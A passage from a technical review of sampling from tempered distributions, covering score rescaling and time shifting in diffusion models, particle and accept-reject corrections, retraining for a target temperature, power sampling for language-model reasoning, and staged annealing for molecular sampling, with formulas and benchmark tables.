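r_t = (α_t² σ² + σ_t²) / (α_t² σ² / k + σ_t²).

Here α_t and σ_t are the strengths of the image and the noise, as before, and σ without a subscript is the user's setting for the standard deviation of a mode. For a single Gaussian of that width, this is the correct multiplier. (The project page by Xu and colleagues prints α_t instead of α_t² in the denominator, so anyone implementing the method should use the formula above.)

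As in the one-Gaussian example, the multiplier moves from about 1 to k as the noise falls. A larger σ makes it change earlier. The table shows r_t at k = 0.93 for a common flow-matching recipe with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t.

| Setting | t = 0.9 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.931 |
| σ = 3 | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.930 |

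A multiplier can't reproduce true tempering because it can't move the centre of the merged modes. But if the goal is to keep each mode's share of the probability the same, that centre should stay where it is, so a multiplier can be nearly right. Xu and colleagues prove that, for equally wide and well-separated Gaussians, the error in the score vanishes at both ends of sampling. The error peaks in between, and the peak shrinks as the modes narrow or move apart.

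The proof assumes that σ matches the width of one mode. If a user set σ to the spread of the whole data set, the method would act while the modes were still merged. With k above 1, it would then pull samples towards the middle, much as constant noise scaling does.

With equally likely Gaussians arranged in a line, ordinary guidance at a scale of 10 favoured the outer modes and constant noise scaling favoured the central ones, while Temporal Score Rescaling with k = 10 kept the modes equally likely. On the handwritten digits, constant noise scaling produced mostly 1s and 9s, while Temporal Score Rescaling with k = 5 and σ = 1 kept roughly the original balance and produced clearer digits.

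### Using it with flow models

Many recent image models predict a velocity v, the direction in which the noisy image should move. Multiplying v itself by r_t would be wrong, because the velocity also includes the systematic fading of the image. The program has to convert the velocity to a noise prediction, rescale that, and convert it back. For the recipe above, the steps are

ε = x + (1 − t) v

new velocity = (r_t ε − x) / (1 − t).

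At t = 1 the second line would divide by zero, but r_t is 1 there, so the program can use the original velocity. For other recipes, the new velocity is

[ r_t (α_t v − α′_t x) + α′_t x ] / α_t,

where α′_t is the rate at which α_t changes with t. The method works with deterministic and stochastic samplers, whereas constant noise scaling needs a sampler that adds noise.

Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by first fixing σ at 1 and searching for the best k by repeatedly halving the range. The user then keeps that k, searches for the best σ in the same way, and repeats both searches once if necessary. This works because, in their tests, quality rose to a single peak and then fell as either setting changed.

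### Where rescaling helps

The table compares ordinary sampling with both methods. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Task and measure | Ordinary | Constant noise scaling | Temporal Score Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, FID | 24.77 | not practical | 22.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, FID | 22.81 | 19.87 | 19.57 |
| Depth on ETH3D, relative error (%) | 7.1 | 6.82 | 6.68 |
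| Depth on NYUv2, relative error (%) | 6.0 | 5.85 | 5.84 |
| Object pose, mean error (degrees) | 0.444 | 0.350 | 0.356 |
| Robot tasks, success (%) | 81.7 | not applied | 82.8 |

The Stable Diffusion 3 result used k = 0.93 and σ = 3, which slightly flattens the distribution. The gain is far larger than the variation of about 0.1 between the five random seeds. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, also rose slightly, from 32.82 to 33.05 on a scale of 100. Xu and colleagues chose these settings based on their scores on Stable Diffusion 3, which tends to overstate a method's benefit, but the same settings also lowered the FID of Flux.1 dev from 53.99 to 51.79 and that of Stable Diffusion 2 to 19.75.

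Most of the visible change is in the detail. A lower k adds texture and eventually noise, while a higher k makes pictures smoother. This fits Karczewski and colleagues' finding that probability density mainly reflects fine detail. Slight flattening helps, plausibly because guidance makes the distribution of samples too narrow, as it did in the Gaussian example. FID and CLIP scores do not show whether the compositions also became more varied, so these results do not support using the method to get more varied ideas from one prompt.

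Constant noise scaling achieved almost the same FID on Stable Diffusion 2, so anyone who already uses a stochastic sampler can get most of the benefit by changing only the noise scale. The best setting increased the noise by about 2 per cent, whereas protein designers reduce it.

Both methods of sharpening improved the depth model, Marigold, as one would expect for a task with one right answer, and the differences between them were small. For object poses, constant noise scaling was slightly better, placing 20.0 per cent of predictions within 0.2 degrees of a correct pose, compared with 18.5 per cent for Temporal Score Rescaling and 9.4 per cent for ordinary sampling. Constant noise scaling divided the noise by 40 in this test, so the sampler added almost none.

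The robot result is much weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues ran Pi-0, a model that controls robots, on ten simulated tasks with k = 1.25 and σ = 0.25, the best settings they found. Each success rate is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests 150 attempts per task. At that number, chance alone could easily produce the 1.1-point rise in the average. One task accounts for most of the rise, going from 80.0 to 88.7 per cent. The average across the other nine rose by only 0.2 points.

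Xu and colleagues also tested proteins, using FoldingDiff, an older backbone generator that scored 0.22 for designability with ordinary sampling. Constant noise scaling and Temporal Score Rescaling both raised the score, but Temporal Score Rescaling kept the samples closer to the distribution of real proteins. They did not repeat the comparison on the larger models where constant noise scaling is most common.

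### Variance-corrective time shifting

Unlike Xu and colleagues, who preserve each mode's share, Li and colleagues aim to change these shares so that rare modes appear more often. Their method, variance-corrective time shifting, starts from the problem caused by multiplying the score by β.

Suppose each mode of the data is a Gaussian of variance v, and adding noise of variance s increases its variance to v + s. Multiplying the score by β corresponds to raising the noisy density to the power β, which gives each mode a variance of (v + s)/β. Tempering the clean data before adding the noise gives the correct variance, v/β + s. At β = 0.5 and s = 1, a narrow mode (v close to 0) would have a variance of about 2 instead of about 1.

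The correction is to ask the network about a different noise level. If the program uses the score for noise of variance βs and multiplies that by β, each mode has the variance

(v + βs) / β = v/β + s,

which is correct. Li and colleagues derive this for modes so narrow that v is negligible, but the algebra holds for any common width. For a single Gaussian, the method gives exactly the tempered distribution.

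At each step of a variance preserving or flow-matching model, the program therefore has to do the following:

1. Find the time t̃ at which the ratio of noise to image is √β times the current ratio.
2. Rescale the noisy image to the strength that the network expects at t̃.
3. Run the network on the rescaled image at time t̃ and multiply its noise prediction by √β.
4. Take an ordinary step at the original time t with the result.

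For the flow-matching recipe above, the first two steps are

t̃ = √β t / (1 − (1 − √β) t) and x̃ = x / (1 − (1 − √β) t).

At β = 0.78 and t = 0.9, for example, the program scales x up by about 12 per cent and passes t = 0.888 to the network. A flow model predicts a velocity, so the program also converts the velocity to a noise prediction and back.

### How far it moves the shares

Li and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of three narrow modes with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. They trained a small network on it and drew 10,000 samples at each setting with a stochastic sampler.

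| β | Target shares | Measured shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.381, 0.309, 0.309 | 0.464, 0.227, 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 0.586, 0.207, 0.207 | 0.640, 0.167, 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.794, 0.091, 0.115 |
| 5 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.001 |

At β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the shares moved about three quarters of the way to their targets. With 10,000 samples, the remaining gap is too large to be due to chance. Part of the imbalance between the two small modes comes from the network, which already favoured one of them at β = 1.

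Even a perfect network would leave a gap, because the derivation assumes separate modes and strong noise merges them. A change of variable shows how large the error is. When a stochastic sampler lowers the noise variance by a small amount δ, time shifting changes x to

x + βδ ∇ log p_{βs}(x) + √δ z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. From the network's point of view, the noise variance is u = βs and it falls by βδ. In those terms, the step is

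x + (βδ) ∇ log p_u(x) + √(βδ) z / √β.

This is an ordinary step with the noise divided by √β, which is constant noise scaling. With a stochastic sampler and small steps, time shifting throughout the run is therefore equivalent to constant noise scaling with the starting noise also divided by √β, and it makes the same errors in each mode's share of the samples. For two equally wide modes and very strong starting noise, a mode with 80 per cent of the samples should fall to 66.7 per cent at β = 0.5, but it falls only to 70.5 per cent.

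A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, so under the same change of variable, time shifting throughout the run is equivalent to ordinary sampling with the starting noise divided by √β.

Time shifting has the practical advantage that a user can turn it off partway through sampling. The noisy image always has the amount of noise the schedule specifies, so ordinary sampling can take over at any step. With constant noise scaling, an image halfway through the run has too much or too little noise, so if ordinary sampling took over there, the network would receive images whose noise level doesn't match the schedule from then on.

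While time shifting is on, the network receives βs as the noise variance, but the image's actual noise variance is s. At β = 0.78, the actual variance is 28 per cent higher than the value the network receives. This mismatch may be one reason pictures become noisy at small β.

### Early, middle and late steps

Li and colleagues divided sampling into three equal parts and applied the method in one part at a time. Applying it in the early, noisiest steps changed the composition. Applying it in the middle steps varied medium-sized structures but kept the composition, and applying it in the late steps changed only fine details. Diversity usually increased most when the method was applied in the early steps, and Stable Diffusion XL was the only exception.

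They then compared the method with ordinary sampling, CADS and the particle method of Skreta and colleagues. They applied every method only in the first third of the steps. The table gives the Vendi score of 16 images per prompt or class. Fidelity is the VQA score or, for DiT, a classifier's accuracy. The margins are two standard deviations.

| Model | Method | Vendi score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
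| DiT, β = 0.20 | Ordinary | 13.45 ± 0.73 | 0.879 ± 0.062 |
| | CADS | 15.03 ± 0.34 | 0.745 ± 0.094 |
| | Particle method | 13.15 ± 0.99 | 0.745 ± 0.116 |
| | Time shifting | 13.86 ± 0.74 | 0.859 ± 0.063 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, β = 0.88 | Ordinary | 14.13 ± 0.50 | 0.819 ± 0.058 |
| | CADS | 14.80 ± 0.29 | 0.820 ± 0.059 |
| | Particle method | 13.89 ± 0.58 | 0.817 ± 0.062 |
| | Time shifting | 14.27 ± 0.49 | 0.824 ± 0.056 |
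| Stable Diffusion XL, β = 0.94 | Ordinary | 12.70 ± 0.68 | 0.903 ± 0.035 |
| | CADS | 13.89 ± 0.46 | 0.810 ± 0.063 |
| | Particle method | 12.94 ± 0.71 | 0.894 ± 0.039 |
| | Time shifting | 13.12 ± 0.65 | 0.904 ± 0.032 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, β = 0.78 | Ordinary | 12.21 ± 0.86 | 0.924 ± 0.036 |
| | CADS | 8.29 ± 0.23 | 0.398 ± 0.059 |
| | Time shifting | 12.43 ± 0.86 | 0.897 ± 0.056 |

Time shifting raised the Vendi score on all four models, but each gain was less than half an image out of 16 and smaller than the margins. All the methods used the same prompts and seeds, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might show a more consistent gain. Li and colleagues argue that the Vendi score may miss the greater variety of styles they see in their pictures.

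CADS produced more variety on three of the models. It was the better choice on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it lost no fidelity. On DiT and Stable Diffusion XL it lost about a tenth of the fidelity or more, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it failed completely. The particle method does not work with flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, and on the other models it added too much noise when β was below 1.

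Li and colleagues' claim that their method has the best CMMD and fidelity on all models holds only among the three methods for adding diversity. Ordinary sampling had better fidelity on DiT and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a better CMMD on DiT and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table also gives only one setting per method, so it does not compare the methods at equal fidelity, and it omits the simplest alternative, lowering the guidance scale.

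Li and colleagues chose these settings by sweeping β from small values towards 1. As β rose, the Vendi score climbed to a peak and then fell back to its ordinary level, while fidelity rose almost steadily. They picked the smallest β that clearly increased variety without a meaningful loss of fidelity. Detailed prompts gained more variety than open ones such as "a dog", which already gave varied pictures. They also applied the method to a model of human motion, but judged those results only by eye.

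### Two targets with one name

Li and colleagues criticise Temporal Score Rescaling for inflating the variance of the modes. In their test on Stable Diffusion XL, lowering its setting added local detail until the pictures were noisy, while the composition changed little. The observation is useful, but Xu and colleagues designed the method to widen the modes, and they state that it leaves each mode's share unchanged. For a single Gaussian with the right σ, it widens the distribution by exactly the intended amount.

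The table compares the methods on the two-hump example at a setting of 0.5, with a stochastic sampler and strong starting noise.

| Method | Share of the large hump | Standard deviation of each hump |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Exact tempering | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Temporal Score Rescaling (target) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Time shifting throughout | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Time shifting until the humps separate | about 0.70 | about 0.50 |

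Time shifting also widens the humps if it stays on until the end of sampling. If it is turned off once the humps separate, ordinary sampling restores their width, so restricting it to early steps matters as much as the shifted noise level.

### Which to use

| Task | Method to try first | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Many different designable proteins | Constant noise scaling | Noise variance multiplied by 0.4 to 0.5 |
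| Depth, pose and other tasks with one right answer | Constant noise scaling if the sampler is stochastic, otherwise Temporal Score Rescaling | k above 1; for poses, k = 7 and σ = 0.5 |
| Images that look too smooth | Temporal Score Rescaling | k = 0.93, σ = 3 |
| More varied compositions from one prompt | Time shifting in the first third of the steps | β between 0.78 and 0.94 for Stable Diffusion models |

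Protein designers should count distinct designable structures and check the balance between helices and sheets, adding fold labels if it matters. Someone who wants more varied pictures should first try a lower guidance scale or a more specific prompt, since the measured gains from time shifting are small. CADS is worth trying on the same model, while checking that the pictures still match the prompt.

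For robot control, the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these methods without testing it on the task itself. None of them suits a physical simulation that has to sample each mode in the correct proportion.

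## Sampling from the tempered distribution itself

Rescaling the score or the noise gives the tempered distribution only in special cases, such as a single Gaussian. Methods designed to sample from p(x)^β for any data distribution need more computation. Some add correction steps during sampling, some generate many samples in parallel and copy or delete them along the way, and others retrain the model.

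### Correction steps at each noise level

Multiplying the score by β makes a diffusion sampler stray from p_t^β, the tempered distribution of the noisy data at noise level t. A sampler that followed p_t^β through every noise level would end at the tempered data distribution. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) keep samples close to a similar sequence of distributions by running MCMC steps at each noise level. They were combining the scores of several models, which causes the same kind of error, and they concluded that the error came from the sampler rather than the models.

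During each pause the program repeats a Langevin step:

x′ = x + (h/2) · β ∇ log p_t(x) + √h z.

Here h is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. For the same amount of noise, this step pulls half as hard as an ordinary stochastic denoising step, because it must keep the distribution fixed rather than narrow it. The pull and the noise balance when the samples follow p_t^β. With enough sufficiently small steps, the samples converge to that distribution from any starting point. The program then lowers the noise level and repeats the process.

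With a practical step size h, the samples do not match the target distribution exactly. If the target is a Gaussian with variance v, the variance of the samples settles at v / (1 − h/(4v)). For v = 0.25 and h = 0.1, the samples have a variance of 0.278.

An accept-reject rule, the Metropolis-Hastings correction, removes this error. The program treats x′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

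min( 1, [ p_t(x′)^β · k(x | x′) ] / [ p_t(x)^β · k(x′ | x) ] ),

where k(x′ | x) is the density of proposing x′ from x. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps x. The unknown normalising constant cancels, but the rule still needs a ratio of densities, and an ordinary diffusion network supplies only the score. Du and colleagues therefore train an energy-based network, which outputs the log density up to a constant and gives the score as its gradient. Skreta and colleagues point out that such networks cost more to train and may fit the data less well.

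More recent work avoids the special network. The difference in log density between two points equals the integral of the score along the line between them, so the score is enough to compute it. *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (Lam, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact accept-reject method that uses only the score, and an approximation that needs less computation, based on Simpson's rule, a standard formula for integrals. Another approach accepts or rejects a whole diffusion path at once. According to *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026), the chance of rejection then falls only with the square root of the step size, even if the score is exact, so halving the rejections would take steps a quarter as long.

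Langevin steps also move samples only a short distance at a time, which is a problem when modes differ in width. In the earlier example of two modes with equal weight, one half as wide as the other, the narrow mode should end with two thirds of the samples at β = 2. But while the noise is strong compared with both widths, p_t^β still gives each mode half. A sixth of all samples therefore has to move from the wide mode to the narrow one as the noise decreases. If the modes are already far apart by then, with an almost empty region between them, Langevin steps could take a very long time to move those samples across.

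### Weighted particles

Copying and deleting samples solves this problem, because no sample has to make the crossing. The Feynman-Kac correctors of Skreta and colleagues run K samples, or particles, at the same time:

1. Move every particle by one ordinary stochastic step, with the score multiplied by β.
2. Compute a weight for each particle from its score.
3. Draw K particles from the current ones with probabilities proportional to their weights, so that some appear several times and others disappear.
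4. Continue to the next noise level.

For a step of length Δt, the logarithm of the weight is

(β − 1) · [ ∇·f + ½ β g² |∇ log p_t(x)|² ] · Δt.

The factor β − 1 makes all weights equal when there is no tempering. The term ∇·f is the rate at which the systematic part of the forward process stretches or shrinks space. In the usual recipes, f fades every pixel by the same proportion, so this term is the same for every particle and doesn't affect the draw. The factor g² is the noise variance that the forward process adds per unit of time. The last factor is the squared length of the score. When β is above 1, it gives more weight to particles in regions where the density changes steeply, because multiplying the score leaves too few particles there.

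Suppose β = 2, the noise variance falls by 0.1, and two particles have squared scores of 1 and 4. Their log weights are 0.1 and 0.4, so their weights are about 1.11 and 1.49, and each draw has a 57 per cent chance of picking the second particle.

The weights require no extra runs of the network, since the sampler has already computed the score. Reducing the noise instead of multiplying the score would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Skreta and colleagues also offer a mixed version that multiplies the score by (β + 1)/2, divides the noise by √β and uses the same weights. The main drawback is that every step takes K runs of the network.

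Their clearest test uses 13 particles that follow the Lennard-Jones law, which means they repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other at slightly larger distances. The sampler started from the network trained at a temperature of 2 and had to produce samples at 1.5 and 0.8 (β = 1.33 and 2.5). The table shows how far the samples were from a reference simulation, so lower is better.

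| Temperature | Sampler | Distances, uncorrected | Distances, corrected | Energies, uncorrected | Energies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Multiplied score | 0.168 | 0.083 | 5.34 | 3.37 |
| 1.5 | Mixed version | 0.095 | 0.066 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | Multiplied score | 0.189 | 0.048 | 14.73 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | Mixed version | 0.108 | 0.047 | 6.49 | 7.02 |

The correction helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The table probably understates the benefit, because Skreta and colleagues left out samples with extreme energies, which came only from the uncorrected samplers and some networks trained at lower temperatures. The corrected samplers also did better on both measures than networks trained directly at the lower temperatures, which are harder to train. At a temperature of 0.8, though, the energies of their samples were still far off.

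### Correcting guidance

The same method can correct classifier-free guidance, which also multiplies scores without following the distribution it is supposed to target. The log weight becomes

½ β(β − 1) g² |∇ log p_t(x | c) − ∇ log p_t(x)|² · Δt,

so the program copies particles where the predictions with and without the prompt differ most.

Skreta and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion XL on eight prompts that each asked for two objects in two different colours. With the formula's weights unchanged, all 64 particles in a batch ended as nearly identical pictures, so they kept one picture per batch and ran 16 batches for each prompt. In a second version, they divided the log weights by a constant and resampled only during part of the run. A batch of 1,024 particles then gave about 16 distinct pictures. In the table, ImageReward is a model's estimate of human preference, and GenEval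 uses an object detector to check whether the picture matches the prompt.

| Method | Particles per picture | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance, β = 7.5 | 1 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Full weights, β = 5.5 | 64 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Reduced weights, β = 5.5 | about 64 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The corrected pictures matched their prompts more often, but each took about 64 times the computation. The test did not compare them with the best-scoring of 64 ordinary pictures, which would take about as much computation. The version with reduced weights scored best on every measure, even though it no longer targets the stated distribution. The gain is therefore weak evidence that sampling from the exact distribution helps.

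### Why a few particles take nearly all the weight

The batches became uniform because the weights were very uneven. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². It is 64 for 64 equal weights and close to 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight.

The unevenness grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose a program draws ordinary samples of D independent standard normal values and tempers them by giving each sample the weight p(x)^(β−1). The effective share of the samples is

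( √(2β − 1) / β )^D.

At β = 2, this share is 87 per cent for a single value and 0.4 per cent for 39 values, the number of coordinates of 13 particles in space. For the 49,152 values of a small picture, it is about 1 in 10^3070, so no feasible number of samples would be enough. Even at β = 1.01, the share for the picture is only 9 per cent. The share falls because each dimension adds its own random contribution to the log weight, and the exponential turns moderate differences in the total into enormous ratios between weights.

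Resampling at every step keeps these ratios from building up, but each round permanently removes some particles. After enough rounds, all the remaining particles descend from one early particle and share its composition. They differ only because of the noise added since then, and late in the run that noise changes only details. Skreta and colleagues found that the weights vary most near the end of sampling, when new variety can no longer arise.

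The problem was milder when they designed small molecules to bind to two proteins at once. At β = 2, resampling improved the predicted binding to both proteins, but the share of valid and distinct molecules fell from 94 to 88 per cent.

### Retraining the model for a new temperature

Retraining moves the cost from sampling to training. Long-horizon temperature scaling, the method of Shih and colleagues, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the original data and gives each example the weight

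w(x) = exp( (β − 1) log p(x) − b ).

The constant b is the average of the first term over the data, which keeps typical weights near 1. Examples drawn from p and weighted by p^(β−1) have the same distribution as examples drawn from p^β, so a model trained on them learns the tempered distribution. Training a diffusion model this way means multiplying each image's usual training error by its weight. The finished model samples as fast as the original.

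Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model for temperatures of 0.999, 0.995 and 0.99 and compared this approach with reducing the noise during sampling. In the pair of settings they illustrate, fine-tuning gave a better FID (3.66 against 3.94) and a slightly higher log likelihood (−3.07 against −3.09).

Uneven weights are a problem here too, so they capped the log weight at 0.5, which limits each image's weight to 1.65. Even at a temperature as mild as T = 0.99, the log weights would have a standard deviation of about 9 if the log densities vary as much as in the CIFAR-10 model that Karczewski and colleagues measured. Nearly half of the images would then reach the cap, and most of the others would have a weight close to zero. Training would roughly amount to dropping the less probable half of the data, a much cruder change than tempering.

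For text, the weight at each position depends only on the probability of what follows, since the earlier words are fixed. This weight restores the factor that token-by-token temperature leaves out. To limit how much the weight varies, Shih and colleagues looked only eight tokens ahead when they fine-tuned GPT-2. They tested the result on 1,400 analogy questions in which three of the four choices began with the same word. With greedy decoding, retraining for T = 0.95 raised the large model's accuracy from 29.0 to 31.7 per cent but lowered the small model's from 27.5 to 23.0 per cent. Retraining did not make the text more like human writing. On MAUVE, which measures this similarity, the large model scored 0.76 without any temperature, 0.57 with a token-by-token temperature of 0.8, and 0.41 after retraining for 0.9.

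These experiments do not show whether the retrained model has the intended temperature. Scheufele, Blohm and Garg (2026), in *Temperature Scaling in Discrete Sequence (Language) Models*, found a way to measure it. If a new model q is the tempered version of p, then any two texts x and x′ satisfy

log [ p(x) / p(x′) ] = T · log [ q(x) / q(x′) ].

The normalising constants cancel, so T is the slope of a line fitted through many pairs of texts. Scheufele and colleagues call this slope the effective temperature.

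By this measure, token-by-token temperature has much less effect than its setting suggests. In GPT-2, a setting of 0.8 gave an effective temperature of 0.94 over whole texts, and a setting of 3, meant to flatten the distribution, gave no more than 1.10. Long-horizon temperature scaling with a target of 0.8 reached 0.89.

Their own training method avoids the unstable weights. It penalises the new model when log p(x) − T log q(x), which would be constant if the tempering were exact, varies from text to text. The method reached 0.86 for a target of 0.8, and 2.50 for a target of 3. It also works for models that fill in the words of a text in varying orders, although computing the probability of a text is much harder for these models.

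Better tempering did not reliably improve answers. Qwen2.5-7B retrained with a target of T = 0.25 solved 39.9 per cent of the competition problems in MATH500, compared with 37.6 per cent using token-by-token temperature. On the programming problems in HumanEval, it solved 37.0 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini did better with retraining on both benchmarks. But Scheufele and colleagues also trained with T = 1, which involves no tempering, and this version did better still in two of the three cases where retraining had helped. Part of the gain therefore came from the extra training.

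### Power sampling for text

Language models are well suited to the accept-reject rule, because they compute the probability of any text exactly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use it to temper whole texts without training, a method known as power sampling:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and write a new ending from there.
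3. Accept or reject the new ending with the Metropolis-Hastings rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

If the new endings came from the model at T = 1, the program would accept one with probability

min( 1, [ p(new ending) / p(old ending) ]^(β−1) ).

At β = 4, it would accept an ending half as probable as the old one only one time in eight. Karan and Du instead sample the endings at T = 0.25, and the general rule corrects for this.

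The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column covers versions of the models trained further on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Test | T = 1 | Low temperature | Power sampling, β = 4 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
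| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Sampling at an ordinary low temperature achieves most of the improvement over T = 1 that Karan and Du emphasise. Power sampling scored between 1.5 and 14.7 points higher than low-temperature sampling. It beat reinforcement learning by 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, mostly because the training had made that model worse at programming. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with power sampling solved more problems than the version trained with reinforcement learning when both had several attempts. With many attempts, it solved as many as the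 untempered model, so it had not lost the ability to find rarer solutions.

For answers averaging 679 tokens, power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With a fixed block size, this factor grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so for an answer ten times as long, power sampling would generate about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Several later methods make this sampling more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated revisions with an estimate of how probable each token's continuations are, and reports cutting latency by a factor of more than ten. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses N weighted candidate texts, called particles, which saves time but needs roughly N times the memory. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026, a different paper from Karan and Du's with the same main title) keep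 the accept-reject rule but concentrate the revisions where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

### Doubts about power sampling

It is unclear whether any of these samplers reaches the tempered distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tested the main types at realistic budgets. With 64 particles and β = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. The accept-reject sampler behaved like hill climbing: it accepted almost any text more probable than the current one, then got stuck. Estimates based on trial continuations depended almost entirely on the most probable continuation.

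A much simpler method produced most of the same gains. It generates several low-temperature samples in parallel and, at regular intervals, keeps the most probable partial texts and copies them. It searches for probable texts rather than sampling from p^β.

Talwar and colleagues then asked whether reaching the target would help. They fine-tuned models to maximise the average of

β log p(x) − log q(x),

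where q is the new model. This average is highest when q is the tempered distribution. The trained models came much closer to the target than the samplers did, but they beat ordinary low temperature only for some models and tasks. The benefit of power sampling thus seems to come mostly from finding probable answers, not from drawing them in the right proportions.

Probable answers are not always good, either. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.8 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems, about the same as greedy decoding at 13.3. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.0 per cent and greedy decoding 11.1. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1. Highly probable text is prone to such repetition, as Holtzman and colleagues had found with beam search.

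Tempering can also harm methods that combine several answers. Self-consistency, for example, draws many answers and takes the most common one. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that power sampling lowered the accuracy of self-consistency by up to 18.5 points, even where it made correct answers more likely on average.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. On the first, the model finds the right answer 60 per cent of the time, always by the same derivation. On the second, two derivations of the right answer have a probability of 20 per cent each, and one wrong derivation has a probability of 30 per cent. Every other answer is rare. A vote among many samples gets both problems right. At β = 4, the chance of a correct answer rises to almost 100 per cent on the first problem but falls to 28 per cent on the second, where the wrong derivation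 now dominates. The average chance of a correct answer rises from 50 to 64 per cent, but the vote now gets only the first problem right.

### Lowering the temperature of molecules in stages

In molecular physics, the samples have to be in the right proportions. In *Progressive Inference-Time Annealing of Diffusion Models for Sampling from Boltzmann Densities*, Akhound-Sadegh, Lee and colleagues (2025) start at a high temperature, where an ordinary simulation moves easily between the shapes of a molecule. They train a diffusion model on that simulation, use weighted particles to sample at a somewhat lower temperature, and train the next model on those samples. They repeat this until they reach the target temperature.

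Small stages keep the weights more even. In the Gaussian calculation with 39 values, a single jump to β = 2 leaves 0.4 per cent of the samples effective. Five equal stages leave 72 per cent effective at each stage, and each starts with a full set of new samples. Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues report the first diffusion-based sampler to handle alanine dipeptide, a small molecule used as a standard test, directly in its atomic coordinates. The sampler needed far fewer energy calculations than a conventional simulation.

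However, more particles cannot correct the network's errors, and tempering amplifies them. If a model trained at 800 kelvin makes one arrangement twice as probable as it should be relative to another, cooling to 300 kelvin increases that factor to about six. The usual weight formula also assumes that the network's densities change with the noise exactly as a true diffusion's would, which is only approximately true of trained networks.

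*Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models* (Wen, Grenioux et al., 2026) corrects both errors with an energy-based network and a longer weight formula that does not need the assumption. During sampling, the method gradually replaces the network's final energy with the one known from physics. In a test that cooled alanine dipeptide from 800 to 300 kelvin, using the known energy reduced the distance between the sampled and reference distributions of the molecule's two main backbone angles from 0.51 to 0.09, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The error in the shares of the main shapes fell from 0.166 to 0.005. The original Feynman-Kac weights were numerically unstable in this test. Across the paper's experiments, using the known energy took 1.1 to 3.6 times as long as omitting it.

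Training a separate model at every stage is wasteful if someone needs samples at many temperatures. *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training* (Nguyen, Dau and Thiéry, 2026) trains one network that takes the temperature as an input. Weights and accept-reject steps correct the samples the network proposes, and the corrected samples become training data for the next temperature. The table compares the results for alanine dipeptide at 300 kelvin; lower values are better.

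| Samples | Error in energies | Error in backbone angles |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive annealing | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| Single network, uncorrected | 3.77 | 0.22 |
| Single network, corrected by weights | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| Single network, stored training samples | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The best choice depends on the quantity of interest. For the 13-particle system, the uncorrected samples had accurate distances but an energy error above 10,000, probably because a few samples had two particles almost overlapping. The weights can also fail. If the training samples miss a mode, resampling can't restore it, and the mode will also be missing at the next temperature.

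### When exactness is worth its price

Chemists use the proportions themselves as a result. The difference in free energy between two shapes, which determines which one is more stable, is

ΔF = −kT ln( P_A / P_B ),

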